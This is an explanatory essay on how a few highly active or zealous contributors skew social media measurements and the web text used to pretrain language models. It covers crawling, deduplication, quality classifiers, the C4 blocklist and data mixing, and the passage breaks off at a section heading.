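# Bias and malicious content in training data, and why ranking systems favour the most zealous contributors

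## How unequal participation becomes unequal influence

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to write by predicting very large amounts of text, much of which people have posted on the web. Its developers then refine it with examples people have labelled and answers people have rated. The software that orders a social media feed also relies on people, using the past behaviour of users to predict which posts a user will click, like, reply to or share.

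In each case the input is a record of people's activity. A contributor is anyone whose posts, edits, labels, ratings or clicks a system uses. Participation inequality means that a small share of people supplies most of the input. This matters because the busiest contributors may not think like everyone else, and a few of them want to steer the result. Participation bias is the gap between what contributors express and what the whole population thinks. Inequality does not always produce this bias, and a short calculation shows when it does.

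### Where the skew enters

Reading Twitter (now X) to learn what Americans think about gun control can give the wrong answer for three reasons. People with Twitter accounts differ from other Americans, and only some account holders write about guns. Also, if every post counts equally, a person who writes forty posts has forty times the influence of a person who writes one. Counting every item equally is called activity weighting, and it is the default.

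Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023) studied this case in *Quantifying participation biases on social media*. They use "selection bias" for the difference between a platform's users and the population, and "participation bias", more narrowly than above, for the difference between the people who discuss a topic and the platform's users. Twitter's users leaned Democratic, with about as many women as men. The researchers took poll results for four groups and estimated which mix of them would best reproduce the opinions in the tweets. In the polls, the share who put controlling gun violence first ranged from 20% of Republican men to 92% of Democratic women. The best-fitting mix contained slightly more Republicans than Democrats, and more men than women. An analyst who corrected only for Twitter's Democratic lean could therefore have made the estimate less accurate.

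Their method is weak because it assumes that a Republican man who tweets about guns thinks like the average Republican man in a poll. If the ones who tweet feel more strongly than that, the calculation will overestimate the number of Republicans.

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a framework for classifying errors in research on online data, distinguishes traces (posts, likes, views) from the users who leave them. A researcher who counts only traces cannot assume that each one comes from a different person. Some traces, such as Wikipedia page views, are not linked to an account, so researchers cannot always work out later how many people left them.

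### Heavy, extreme and zealous contributors

A heavy contributor supplies far more input than the typical one, whatever their views, whereas an extreme contributor holds a view far from the population's average but may post only once a year. Some heavy contributors are hobbyists, and others are bots. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) lists bots, including those that moderate discussions, among the possible reasons why activity in large Reddit forums is so concentrated.

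A zealous contributor is someone who contributes heavily because of a strong conviction. The conviction need not be extreme, since people can campaign tirelessly for a view that most of their neighbours share. Heavy contributors who simply enjoy posting may represent a forum's members quite well, but zealous ones probably will not, unless the zeal on opposing sides happens to balance out.

### Measuring how unequal activity is

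Online activity usually has a heavy tail, meaning that most people do little or nothing while a few do hundreds of times more than the average. A common approximation is the power law, in which the number of people who post *k* items is proportional to *k* raised to a negative power. *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few* (Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper, 2015) puts that power at about −2.1 for tweets from the spring of 2009. At that rate, people who posted 200 times were roughly a quarter as common as people who posted 100 times. Many accounts are ten times as active as the average account, a gap that never occurs in human height.

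A Lorenz curve of activity plots the share of all items produced by the least active 10% of people, then the least active 20%, and so on. If everyone contributed equally, the curve would be a straight diagonal, and the more concentrated the activity is, the further the curve sags below that diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone contributes equally and nearly 1 when one person contributes everything. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.839 for activity on Moltbook, a social network of AI agents, which is higher than the coefficient for income in almost any country.

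Such figures depend heavily on who is counted. Leaving out lurkers, the people who read but never contribute, can cut the coefficient by more than half. The length of the period matters too. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that 5.8% of active users wrote half of the tweets in one week, but 2.4% wrote half of the tweets over three months.

The best-known summary of this pattern is the 90-9-1 rule. *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality* (Nielsen, 2006) states that in a typical online community, 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally, and 1% make nearly all the contributions. This rule of thumb describes single communities and not the internet as a whole, since someone who only reads one forum may post often on another. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) found that the rule held in all four networks. It fits Twitter in 2009 less well,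 since 29% of accounts in the data that Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper used posted at least once in three months.

### From inequality to bias

Take a population of *N* people. Person *i* contributes $n_i$ items, and $y_i$ is 1 if that person holds a certain view and 0 if not. A bar over a symbol means the average over all *N* people, including the silent ones, so $\bar{y}$ is the share of the population that holds the view. The share among the items is

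$$\bar{y}_{\text{items}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i y_i}{\sum_i n_i} = \frac{\overline{ny}}{\bar{n}}$$

The covariance of activity and opinion measures whether the two rise together. By definition it is $\text{Cov}(n,y) = \overline{ny} - \bar{n}\,\bar{y}$. Solve that for $\overline{ny}$, divide by $\bar{n}$, and the result is

$$\bar{y}_{\text{items}} - \bar{y} = \frac{\text{Cov}(n,y)}{\bar{n}}$$

This is exact, for any population and any pattern of activity. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, derive the same identity with followers in place of posts. They also split the covariance into its parts, which makes the gap a product of three numbers:

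$$\bar{y}_{\text{items}} - \bar{y} = \rho \times \frac{\sigma_n}{\bar{n}} \times \sigma_y$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between activity and opinion, and $\sigma_n/\bar{n}$ is the standard deviation of activity divided by its mean, which measures how unequal activity is. The standard deviation of opinion, $\sigma_y$, is largest when the population is evenly split.

If the correlation is zero, so is the expected gap, however unequal the activity. For example, if one member writes 90% of the posts in each of many forums, but opinions have no bearing on who writes, the posts across all the forums will lean the way the members lean. Any single forum will still mostly reflect the opinions of its one prolific author. Inequality therefore adds noise, but it creates expected bias only by multiplying an existing correlation between activity and opinion.

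That correlation can have either sign. Alipourfard and colleagues compared the share of Twitter users who had used a hashtag with the average share among the accounts each user followed. (This averages over each user's own feed, a slight variation on the identity.) For #ferguson, a hashtag associated with a social movement, the shares were 3.1% and 12.1%. By contrast, #oscars looked rarer than it was, in part because its users tended to have fewer followers.

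### A worked example

Suppose a forum has 1,000 members. Of these, 200 heavy posters post four items each, 200 members post one item each, and 600 post nothing. Among the heavy posters, 70% support a certain view, compared with 30% of everyone else. Within each of these two groups, supporters and opponents post equally often, and every item reflects its author's view.

| Group | People | Items each | All items | Supporters | Supporters' items |
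|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy posters | 200 | 4 | 800 | 140 | 560 |
| Light posters | 200 | 1 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Silent members | 600 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 380 | 620 |

Only 38% of the members support the view, but 62% of the items do, so a reader of the forum sees a clear majority for a view that most members reject.

The identity gives the same gap of 24 points. The average of activity times opinion is 620/1,000, or 0.62. Mean activity is 1 and mean opinion is 0.38, so the covariance is 0.62 − (1 × 0.38) = 0.24. Dividing by the mean activity of 1 leaves this unchanged. The correlation between activity and opinion is only about 0.32, so many heavy posters oppose the view and many silent members support it.

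Of the 400 people who post at all, 200 (50%) support the view. The silence of the other 600 therefore accounts for 12 points of the gap, and the extra posts of heavy contributors account for the other 12. Counting each contributor once would remove only the second 12, because removing the first would require information about people who never posted. If the forum's members were also unrepresentative of their country, where, say, 33% hold the view, that would widen the gap by another 5 points.

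The forum's Gini coefficient is 0.72, or 0.30 if silent members are excluded. If the heavy posters supported the view at the same 30% rate as everyone else, the gap would disappear, but the Gini coefficient would not change.

A sample of items also overstates how active the typical member is. The average member posts one item, but a randomly chosen item comes from someone who has posted 3.4 on average, because busy members post more of the items. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) describes the general effect, called the inspection paradox, in which sampling in proportion to size makes large units look typical. The same mechanism explains why people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. The effect grows stronger as the tail of the distribution gets heavier.

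### How many people the items are worth

Survey statisticians have long had to deal with samples in which some respondents count for more than others. A formula by Leslie Kish converts such a sample into an equivalent number of equally weighted people:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i n_i\right)^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}$$

In the example, the contributors' item counts sum to 1,000, and the squares of those counts sum to 200 × 16 + 200 × 1 = 3,400. The 400 contributors therefore count as 1,000,000/3,400, or about 294. *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for weighting surveys, gives an equivalent formula that divides the number of contributors by one plus the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. Here that is 400/1.36, again about 294.

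This should not be reassuring. *balance* (2023), which describes another weighting package, points out that Kish's formula assumes the weights are uncorrelated with the answers. If that held on the forum, activity weighting would raise the typical error only from about 2.4 points to 2.8. But the heavy posters lean one way, and the actual error is 24 points. Asking four members at random would typically be about as accurate as reading all 1,000 posts.

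More data does not help if the correlation persists. When each person appears in the data either once or not at all, $n_i$ is 1 or 0 and its mean is the fraction of the population that appears. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, give the identity in this form and connect it to work by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng on why very large samples can produce badly wrong estimates. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) reports that, for estimating Donald Trump's vote share, responses from 2.3 million potential voters, about 1% of the American electorate, were no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 who all answered truthfully. By the formula in that paper, a correlation of about 0.005 between responding and supporting Trump is enough to cause this loss of accuracy, and it is too small to notice by looking at the data.

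Meng calls this problem the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the idea to a poll for the 2024 presidential election. If the forum were a thousand times larger with the same proportions, the conventional margin of error around the 62% would shrink from 3 points to 0.1, but the true figure would still be 38%.

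### Accident and manipulation

This can happen without anyone trying to mislead. The heavy posters in the example may just care more about the subject. The identity includes terms for activity and opinion but not for motive, so accidental and deliberate skews of the same size look identical in it.

Suppose one newcomer joins the forum and posts 240 items against the view. The share of items supporting the view drops from 62% to 50%, and the effective number of contributors falls from 294 to about 25. If each contributor counted once, the same newcomer would move the result by about a tenth of a percentage point. Weighting by activity therefore lets a manipulator gain influence by posting more, either by hand or with a script.

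Accidental skew also tends to be steadier than deliberate manipulation. In a sample of Facebook users, Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found that 72% of the most active group in the first year were still in that group when activity was counted over three years. An analyst may be able to estimate such a stable pattern and adjust for it. But a manipulator can see the adjustment and change tactics, for example, by opening more accounts if the forum limits the number of items per account.

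## Who the most active contributors are

How much activity weighting misleads depends on who contributes most. People who post a lot in general are fairly ordinary, but those who post a lot about politics are not.

### How few people write most of the posts

Pew Research Center (2019), a US polling organisation, matched survey respondents to their Twitter accounts and found that the most active 10% of American adult users wrote 80% of that group's tweets. In the summer of 2021, the top 25% of US adult users produced 97% of the group's tweets, according to Pew's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*. Pew's newest figure of this kind comes from *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* (Bestvater, 2024), which combined a survey from August 2023 with the accounts of 869 respondents and found that the top 25% had made 98% of the group's public videos.

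These numbers do not form a trend, because the platforms and cut-offs differ. The most active users may also post less than the numbers suggest. About half of TikTok's American adult users had never posted a video, and the median poster had six public ones, so a user with six videos was near the top quarter.

Vuorio and Horne (2023), in *A lurking bias*, analysed 49 million Reddit comments from January 2015. The most active 1% of commenters wrote 25% of the comments, and the most active 10% wrote 68%. These figures exclude people who only read.

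In 2021, only 14% of posts by the most active quarter of Twitter users were original tweets, and about half were retweets. A count of posts therefore partly measures which messages a few people chose to pass on.

### Posting a lot and posting about politics

In 2021 Pew Research Center compared Twitter users who tweeted at least 20 times a month with those who tweeted less. The two groups had similar attitudes and, apart from age, similar demographics. When asked their main reason for using Twitter, 47% of the frequent tweeters chose entertainment and only 17% chose expressing opinions. Most of them tweeted often without being zealous. Bestvater found no significant difference between the political parties in who had ever posted on TikTok.

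Political posts come from a different set of people. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used two large national election surveys that asked people how often they posted about politics on Facebook and Twitter, and how warmly they felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings measures affective polarization, or how much more someone likes one party than the other. On both platforms, political posting rose with that gap. Similarly, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that the most active raters on Community Notes, X's crowd fact-checking system, tend to be the most politically polarized.

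Strong feelings on opposing sides can cancel out in an average. Suppose a quarter of users are fierce Democrats, a quarter are fierce Republicans and half are lukewarm, with equal numbers leaning each way. If each partisan posts four times and each lukewarm user once, the partisans write 80% of the posts, but the parties remain evenly balanced. The posts would give an accurate estimate of party support but make Americans look angrier than they are.

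The partisan skew of political posting on Twitter reversed between 2020 and 2024. Weighted by how often people posted about politics, Democratic voters led by about 45 points in 2020. By 2024 Republican voters had a modest lead, although the platform's users still leaned slightly Democratic. Törnberg converted answers such as "multiple times per day" into assumed numbers of posts, so the size of the swing is approximate. But an analyst who applied a 2020 correction unchanged in 2024 would have pushed the estimate the wrong way.

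Who speaks up also depends on the topic. For their study of gun violence, Pokhriyal and colleagues analysed about 3 million tweets matched to eight poll questions from 2019. They removed bots and verified accounts, and trained a classifier to sort tweets into those for and against gun control. They then averaged each person's tweets, so that someone who tweeted forty times counted once. They estimated that Republicans outnumbered Democrats among participants by 59% to 41%, although 35% of the platform's users were Republican and 60% were Democratic. Because each person counted once, this gap reflects only who chose to speak.

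A separate method that guesses gender from profiles supported their finding that men were overrepresented, but they had no similar check for party. Guns were the only real topic they studied, so they did not measure how the bias varies between topics. They also simulated 21 topics, each with a partisan skew they had chosen, to test whether their own method could recover it. In the main test, it recovered the skew to within about 3 percentage points on average.

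In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. People who read without commenting were more likely to see the discussions as toxic and disrespectful. But among commenters, those who saw the most toxicity wrote the most, as did those who felt furthest from the group's views. Hostility may silence some people and provoke others, though heavy commenters may also have seen more hostility because they got into more arguments. Offering $2 for each day with a serious comment made participation somewhat more equal, but reminders to be civil had no detectable effect.

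Some evidence points the other way. Vuorio and Horne studied Reddit comments that mentioned Islam, Muslims or Arabs in the month of the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The most active quarter of users wrote 91% of these comments, but their language was less negative on average than that of the least active quarter. The researchers counted positive and negative words, which captures tone better than opinion. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that politically extreme users of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, shared links to less reliable sources. This was true whether they had posted fewer than ten times or more than a hundred, and activity made no significant difference.

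### The few accounts behind false news and abuse

Fake news comes from far fewer people than other political news does. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered US voters from August to November 2020. Of these, 2,107 people (0.3%) posted 80% of the links to fake news sites, which pose as news outlets but lack editorial checks on accuracy. For other political news, 11,199 people posted 80% of the links.

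The researchers call the 2,107 "supersharers". Their average age was 58, 59% were women, and 64% were registered Republicans. The researchers estimated that at most about 7% were bots. Three quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, apparently made by hand. About 5% of the voters in the study followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied roughly a quarter of the fake news that reached their average follower.

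The study has no direct evidence of motive, although such persistence looks like conviction. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues leave open whether supersharers were activists, were trying to deceive people or were spreading falsehoods unintentionally. Fake news made up less than a fifth of the political links supersharers posted.

Abuse on Reddit is also concentrated in a small share of accounts, partly because those accounts post so much overall. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, identified 929,000 accounts that posted over 14 million toxic comments in 18 months. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, report that these accounts were 3.1% of active accounts but wrote a third of everything on the site, more than 559 million comments. Only about 2.5% of their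 comments were toxic.

A single toxic comment was enough for an account to count as toxic, and people who write more have more chances to write one. If every comment on Reddit had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic, an account with 1,000 comments would have a 63% chance of qualifying, compared with 0.5% for an account with five. Heavy commenters would dominate the toxic group without being ruder than anyone else. The data therefore show that few accounts post severe abuse, but not that heavy commenters are unusually hostile.

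### What other people take to be normal

Forum readers see the comments and have to guess how many people wrote them. Lee and colleagues asked 1,090 Americans, across three studies, what share of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments. The average guess was about 41%, and the measured figure was 3.1%. In the first study, participants were nearly right that such accounts wrote 38% of all content, when the true share was 33%, but they wrongly assumed that this content came from a large number of people.

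The size of their overestimate depends on how toxicity is defined. The 3.1% figure counts a comment only if a classifier predicts that nine in ten people would find it toxic. If the threshold is five in ten, the share of accounts rises to 33%, and the overestimate shrinks from 38 points to 8. Participants in the second study were good at identifying the sample comments that met the strict definition, so misunderstanding it does not explain the error.

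Social media may not be the only cause of this impression. People tend to overestimate the size of small groups in general, and participants who spent more time on Reddit were no more or less accurate than others. The impression can also reach people who never use these platforms. Tech Policy Press' *What a new study reveals about the production-consumption gap on social media* describes how researchers draw skewed conclusions from posts, and how those conclusions then reach the public and legislators.

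Lee and colleagues also tested a correction on 611 people. Some learned the true figures, while a control group read about Reddit's history. Those who learned the figures felt more positive, saw less moral decline in the country, and were less likely to underestimate how much other Americans wanted less harmful content. Their general cynicism and their trust in human nature did not change.

### When effort is a sign of skill

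In some projects, the most active contributors are also the most skilled. Space Warps asked volunteers to search telescope images for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies or groups of galaxies whose gravity bends and magnifies the light of objects behind them. About 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications in eight months (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, *Space Warps*, 2015). In the first stage, 1% of volunteers made 90% of the contribution, and nearly all the volunteers who put in a lot of effort were highly skilled.

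The project could measure skill because it mixed test images into the stream. Some contained simulated lenses, and others were images that experts had found to be empty. Volunteers learned immediately whether they had classified a test image correctly. From these answers, the software estimated how often each volunteer marked real lenses and how often they marked empty images. It used both rates to update the odds that a new image contained a lens:

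$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{marks it} \mid \text{lens})}{P(\text{marks it} \mid \text{no lens})}$$

For example, if a volunteer marks 90% of lenses and 10% of empty images, each of their marks multiplies the odds that an image contains a lens by nine. The starting probability was 1 in 5,000, so six marks in a row from such volunteers would take an image past the 95% threshold for a candidate. The marks would have to come from six different volunteers, because nobody could classify the same image twice. A volunteer who marks lenses and empty images at the same rate doesn't change the odds, however many marks they make.

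In the first stage, this weighting found about 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When the researchers counted every volunteer's classification equally, they never reached 80%.

Part of the link between effort and skill comes from how skill was measured. The software initially rated every volunteer as if they were guessing, so those who classified only a few images had little chance to show any skill. This does not explain why so few of the volunteers who classified many images were bad at the task.

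Space Warps volunteers worked on questions with checkable answers and heard about their mistakes. People can improve with practice under those conditions, and a project can give less weight to those who do not. A debate about gun control has no equivalent of the simulated lens, and feedback there mostly comes as approval. In the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, people whose earlier comments had earned upvotes went on to comment more. On the messaging service Telegram, *From toxicity to conformity* found that more active users tended to conform more closely to their group's norms on toxic language. Long effort on a contested question may therefore show how much someone cares, or how well they fit in, without showing that they are right. Labelling data for AI systems, where a few people also do much of the work, includes both kinds of task. Annotators can check whether a photograph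 contains a bicycle, but they may never agree on whether a joke is offensive.

### Concentrated votes in the German Pirate Party

People with outsized influence do not always use it against the majority, even on contested questions. The German Pirate Party, which grew out of a movement for copyright reform and free access to information, polled its members on the online platform LiquidFeedback. Members could vote on proposals themselves or delegate their vote to another member, who could delegate it again. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed nearly 500,000 votes on 6,517 proposals from 2010 to 2013.

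Most members received no delegations, while a few "super-voters" collected many, and 38 people held more than 100. Those who received delegations were also unusually active, casting a median of 64 votes, compared with 8 for all voters. Before delegating, members had voted the same way as their chosen delegate only 61% of the time, compared with 51% for a random pair.

When Kling and colleagues removed all the delegated votes, 15.1% of the results changed. Powerful voters reversed the outcome in only about a third of the votes they could have decided alone. Members with more delegations also agreed with the majority more often than other members did.

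Kling and colleagues suggest that super-voters held back because their votes were public and members could withdraw a delegation at any time. They did not test this explanation, and they warn that the restraint might not last. Delegations also became more concentrated over the period. Members of an ordinary forum cannot withdraw the extra weight that heavy posters have, because they never delegated it.

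## How web text is chosen for training language models

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of text. If developers used everything people put online, each writer would count in proportion to how much they wrote. In practice, developers discard most of the web and repeat some of the rest. The weight of writer *i* is

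$$W_i = \sum_d c_d\,k_d\,r_d\,t_d$$

The sum runs over the writer's pages, where page *d* has $t_d$ tokens. The factor $c_d$ is 1 if a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) fetched the page, and $k_d$ is 1 if the developer kept it; each is 0 otherwise. The page appears $r_d$ times in training.

Suppose one person writes 100 web pages and another writes 20, each 500 tokens long. The developer keeps ten pages from each writer, but uses the first writer's pages once and the second writer's seven times. The first writer then supplies 5,000 tokens of training data and the second supplies 35,000, despite writing a fifth as much.

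The identity from the forum example still holds when $W_i$ replaces the number of items. A filter that rejects one side's pages more often can therefore create a bias even among people who all write the same amount.

### What the crawler fetches

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, an archive run by a nonprofit foundation. Its crawler downloads two to three billion pages about once a month, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026). Common Crawl ranks sites by harmonic centrality, which gives a site 1 point for every site that links to it directly, 1/2 for every site two links away, 1/3 for every site three links away, and so on. Only people who publish web pages can raise a site's score by linking to it.

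Paris and colleagues model the web as a stable core of well-linked addresses that every crawl captures, and a changing shell that each crawl only samples. If the core were a tenth of the web and a crawl captured a fifth of the rest, the core would make up 36% of that crawl. Filtering happens after the crawl, so it cannot recover pages the crawler never fetched.

The number and pattern of links to a site are poor predictors of whether developers will want its pages. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated crawls that could fetch only 10% of the available pages. Visiting sites in order of centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting them at random. A crawler that knew each site's quality in advance would have collected four to eight times as many. "High-quality" here means that a page scored well on the classifiers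 developers use to filter text, so the test doesn't show whether centrality or the classifiers are the better measure of quality. Ostendorff proposes sampling about three pages per site and downloading more from sites where those pages score well. This would collect more of the pages developers want, but any preferences built into the classifiers would then affect which pages are downloaded as well as which are kept.

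Common Crawl does not include pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). People who post heavily on closed platforms therefore have less direct influence on pretraining than people who write on open blogs and forums.

Web text also represents languages and regions unevenly. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little text online, while Icelandic has a lot for a language with about 320,000, according to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025). *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that servers in the United States hosted 51% of the pages in C4, a filtered copy of one Common Crawl snapshot from 2019. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, hosted about 3% as many pages as the United States, although some Indian writers use servers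 abroad. In FineWeb, a large, more recent open training set, the amount of text about cultural topics differs between regions by a factor of more than 100, according to *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026).

### What happens to copies

The same text often appears at many web addresses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a count for each cleaning step. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Simple rules about length, symbols, repetition, spam and language removed 85% of them. Of the 38.7 billion that remained, two thirds were exact copies of other documents. Removing those left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion.

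This step reduces the weight of anyone whose words other sites reprint, such as news agencies, publicists and spammers, but doesn't affect heavy contributors who write something new each time. One person's article that appears on 1,200 sites is reduced to a single document, while someone who writes 1,200 different posts keeps all of them.

Some developers restore part of the lost weight because widely copied text tends to be better than average. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, assigns a weight of 3 to documents with two to five copies, rising to 10 for those with more than 1,000. The reprinted article would then count ten times. Copying works like a vote under this system, but the weight is capped at 10, even for a document with 100,000 copies.

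### How votes become a quality score

Developers also need to decide which remaining pages are worth training on, and several have relied on Reddit votes. In 2019 OpenAI built WebText, the training set for its model GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). OpenAI did not release the data, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues studied an open replica in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). In the replica, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and large British and American news outlets supplied the most. The people choosing the links were also unusual, as 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

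WebText used votes to select particular pages. A later method uses them to train a classifier, which can then score pages that no Reddit user has ever seen. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project to compare ways of selecting training data, describes the steps:

1. Take a question from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, and pair it with the answer that has the highest karma.
2. Label these pairs "high quality", along with examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by AI. Label randomly chosen web pages "low quality".
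3. Train a simple text classifier on 200,000 examples of each kind.
4. Score every page in the collection, and keep those above a chosen percentile.

With equal numbers of each kind, an ideal classifier would give text *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{f_{\text{ref}}(x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(x) + f_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $f_{\text{ref}}$ is how common such text is among the chosen examples and $f_{\text{web}}$ is how common it is on the web. A style that is five times as common in the examples as on the web scores 5/6, or 0.83. The score measures resemblance to the examples. It contains no separate test of whether a page is true or well argued.

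The votes of a few people with particular tastes in explanations can therefore lower the weight given to text by a writer who has never used Reddit. But the classifier learns mainly about style and subject, so it will favour a political opinion only to the extent that people who hold it write in the style or about the subjects it favours.

This classifier, or data it filtered, is still in use. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second classifier. The developers of Olmo 3 trained their own version and added conversations with chatbots to the positive examples. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens that includes the DataComp-LM set and FineWeb-Edu, a set of pages that another classifier rated as educational. Its developers used these earlier projects' quality filters instead of designing their own, so one team's choice of examples can affect many later models.

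### Whose writing the filters keep

OpenAI filtered the web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 model, with a classifier trained to recognise text like Wikipedia, books and WebText. To find out whose writing such a filter keeps, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. School newspapers were a useful test because the researchers could match each one to data about its area.

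Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, though each difference was modest once the researchers controlled for the others. An increase of 17 percentage points in the share of local adults with a degree was associated with a one-point rise in the average score, as was a doubling of home values. Together, the measured features of schools and their areas explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers. Subject mattered far more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food. Pieces written in the first or second person scored about five points lower than others.

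The scores did not reflect accuracy. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored similarly, and many from unreliable outlets scored highly. The schools all used the same website template and were not a random sample, but that doesn't affect the comparison of news outlets, which used separate data.

*AboutMe* (2024) tested ten filters on websites whose owners had described themselves. A filter's results can closely follow the examples used to train it. With a filter trained on pages linked from Reddit, keeping only the top-scoring tenth of all pages retained 43% of game developers' pages, while removing only the bottom tenth eliminated 31% of home inspectors' pages. Most filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, partly because many companies' pages consisted of short product listings.

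Which writers a quality filter favours depends on the examples used to train it. The GPT-3 and Reddit-link filters gave high scores to news. But *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained on Reddit explanations and OpenHermes and found well-written news articles with scores near zero, apparently because they did not look like answers to questions.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. The researchers' software identified African American Language in 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, but in only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. The true shares are probably lower, because speakers of the dialect checked a sample of the documents the software had picked out of C4, another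 dataset, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names.

### The C4 word blocklist

C4's developers also deleted every document that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, most of them sexual. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this filter.

The list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier had labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English. Among identity terms, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. Of 100,000 deleted documents grouped by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. In a small sample of deleted documents that mentioned lesbian or gay people, 22% of those with "lesbian"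 and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The list caught a lot of what its users wanted to remove, but it also removed much of what other people had written using the same words.

C4 would have been unrepresentative even without its blocklist. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in 0.07% of C4's documents and in 0.11% of documents in the version without the blocklist. Most of the shortage arose earlier, from what people had put on the open web and which pages the crawler had fetched.

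The same list still has uneven effects on newer data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tests four filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages exclude sentences that passed every filter, so they are not rates for the web as a whole.

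### Mixing and repeating sources

After filtering, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. These are the amounts for Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, in billions of tokens:

| Source | Available | Used | Average uses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 | 409 | 2.99 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.46 |
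| arXiv research papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.37 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 |

A token of code counted more than five times as much as a token from an ordinary web page, even though the web pages had already passed the earlier cleaning. This weighting favoured text by programmers and mathematicians over text by most other people.

The developers trained many very small models on different mixtures, tested them, and used the results to predict which mixture would score best. The tests emphasised mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, and changing the tests changed the mixture. Nobody intended the resulting preference for programmers' opinions. The people who write benchmarks therefore help decide whose text gets more weight in training, probably without thinking of their work that way.

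Developers may then use the quality score again to decide how often to repeat each page. In the example in Olmo 3's report, they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of web pages on a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. An ordinary filter gives every page that passes the same weight, but with repetition, a closer resemblance to a popular Reddit explanation or a chatbot's answer can multiply a writer's influence.

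Reddit also appears directly in a later, much smaller stage of Olmo 3's training. The developers chose forums on academic subjects and had an AI model rewrite posts and comments as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of that stage's 100 billion tokens.

Older models relied more openly on a few favoured sources. Dodge and colleagues report that GPT-3's training mix included 22% from an expanded version of WebText and 3% from English Wikipedia. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of the data in Olmo 3's main training stage, although the web pages in that data may also include copies of Wikipedia articles.

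### When a few people write the source

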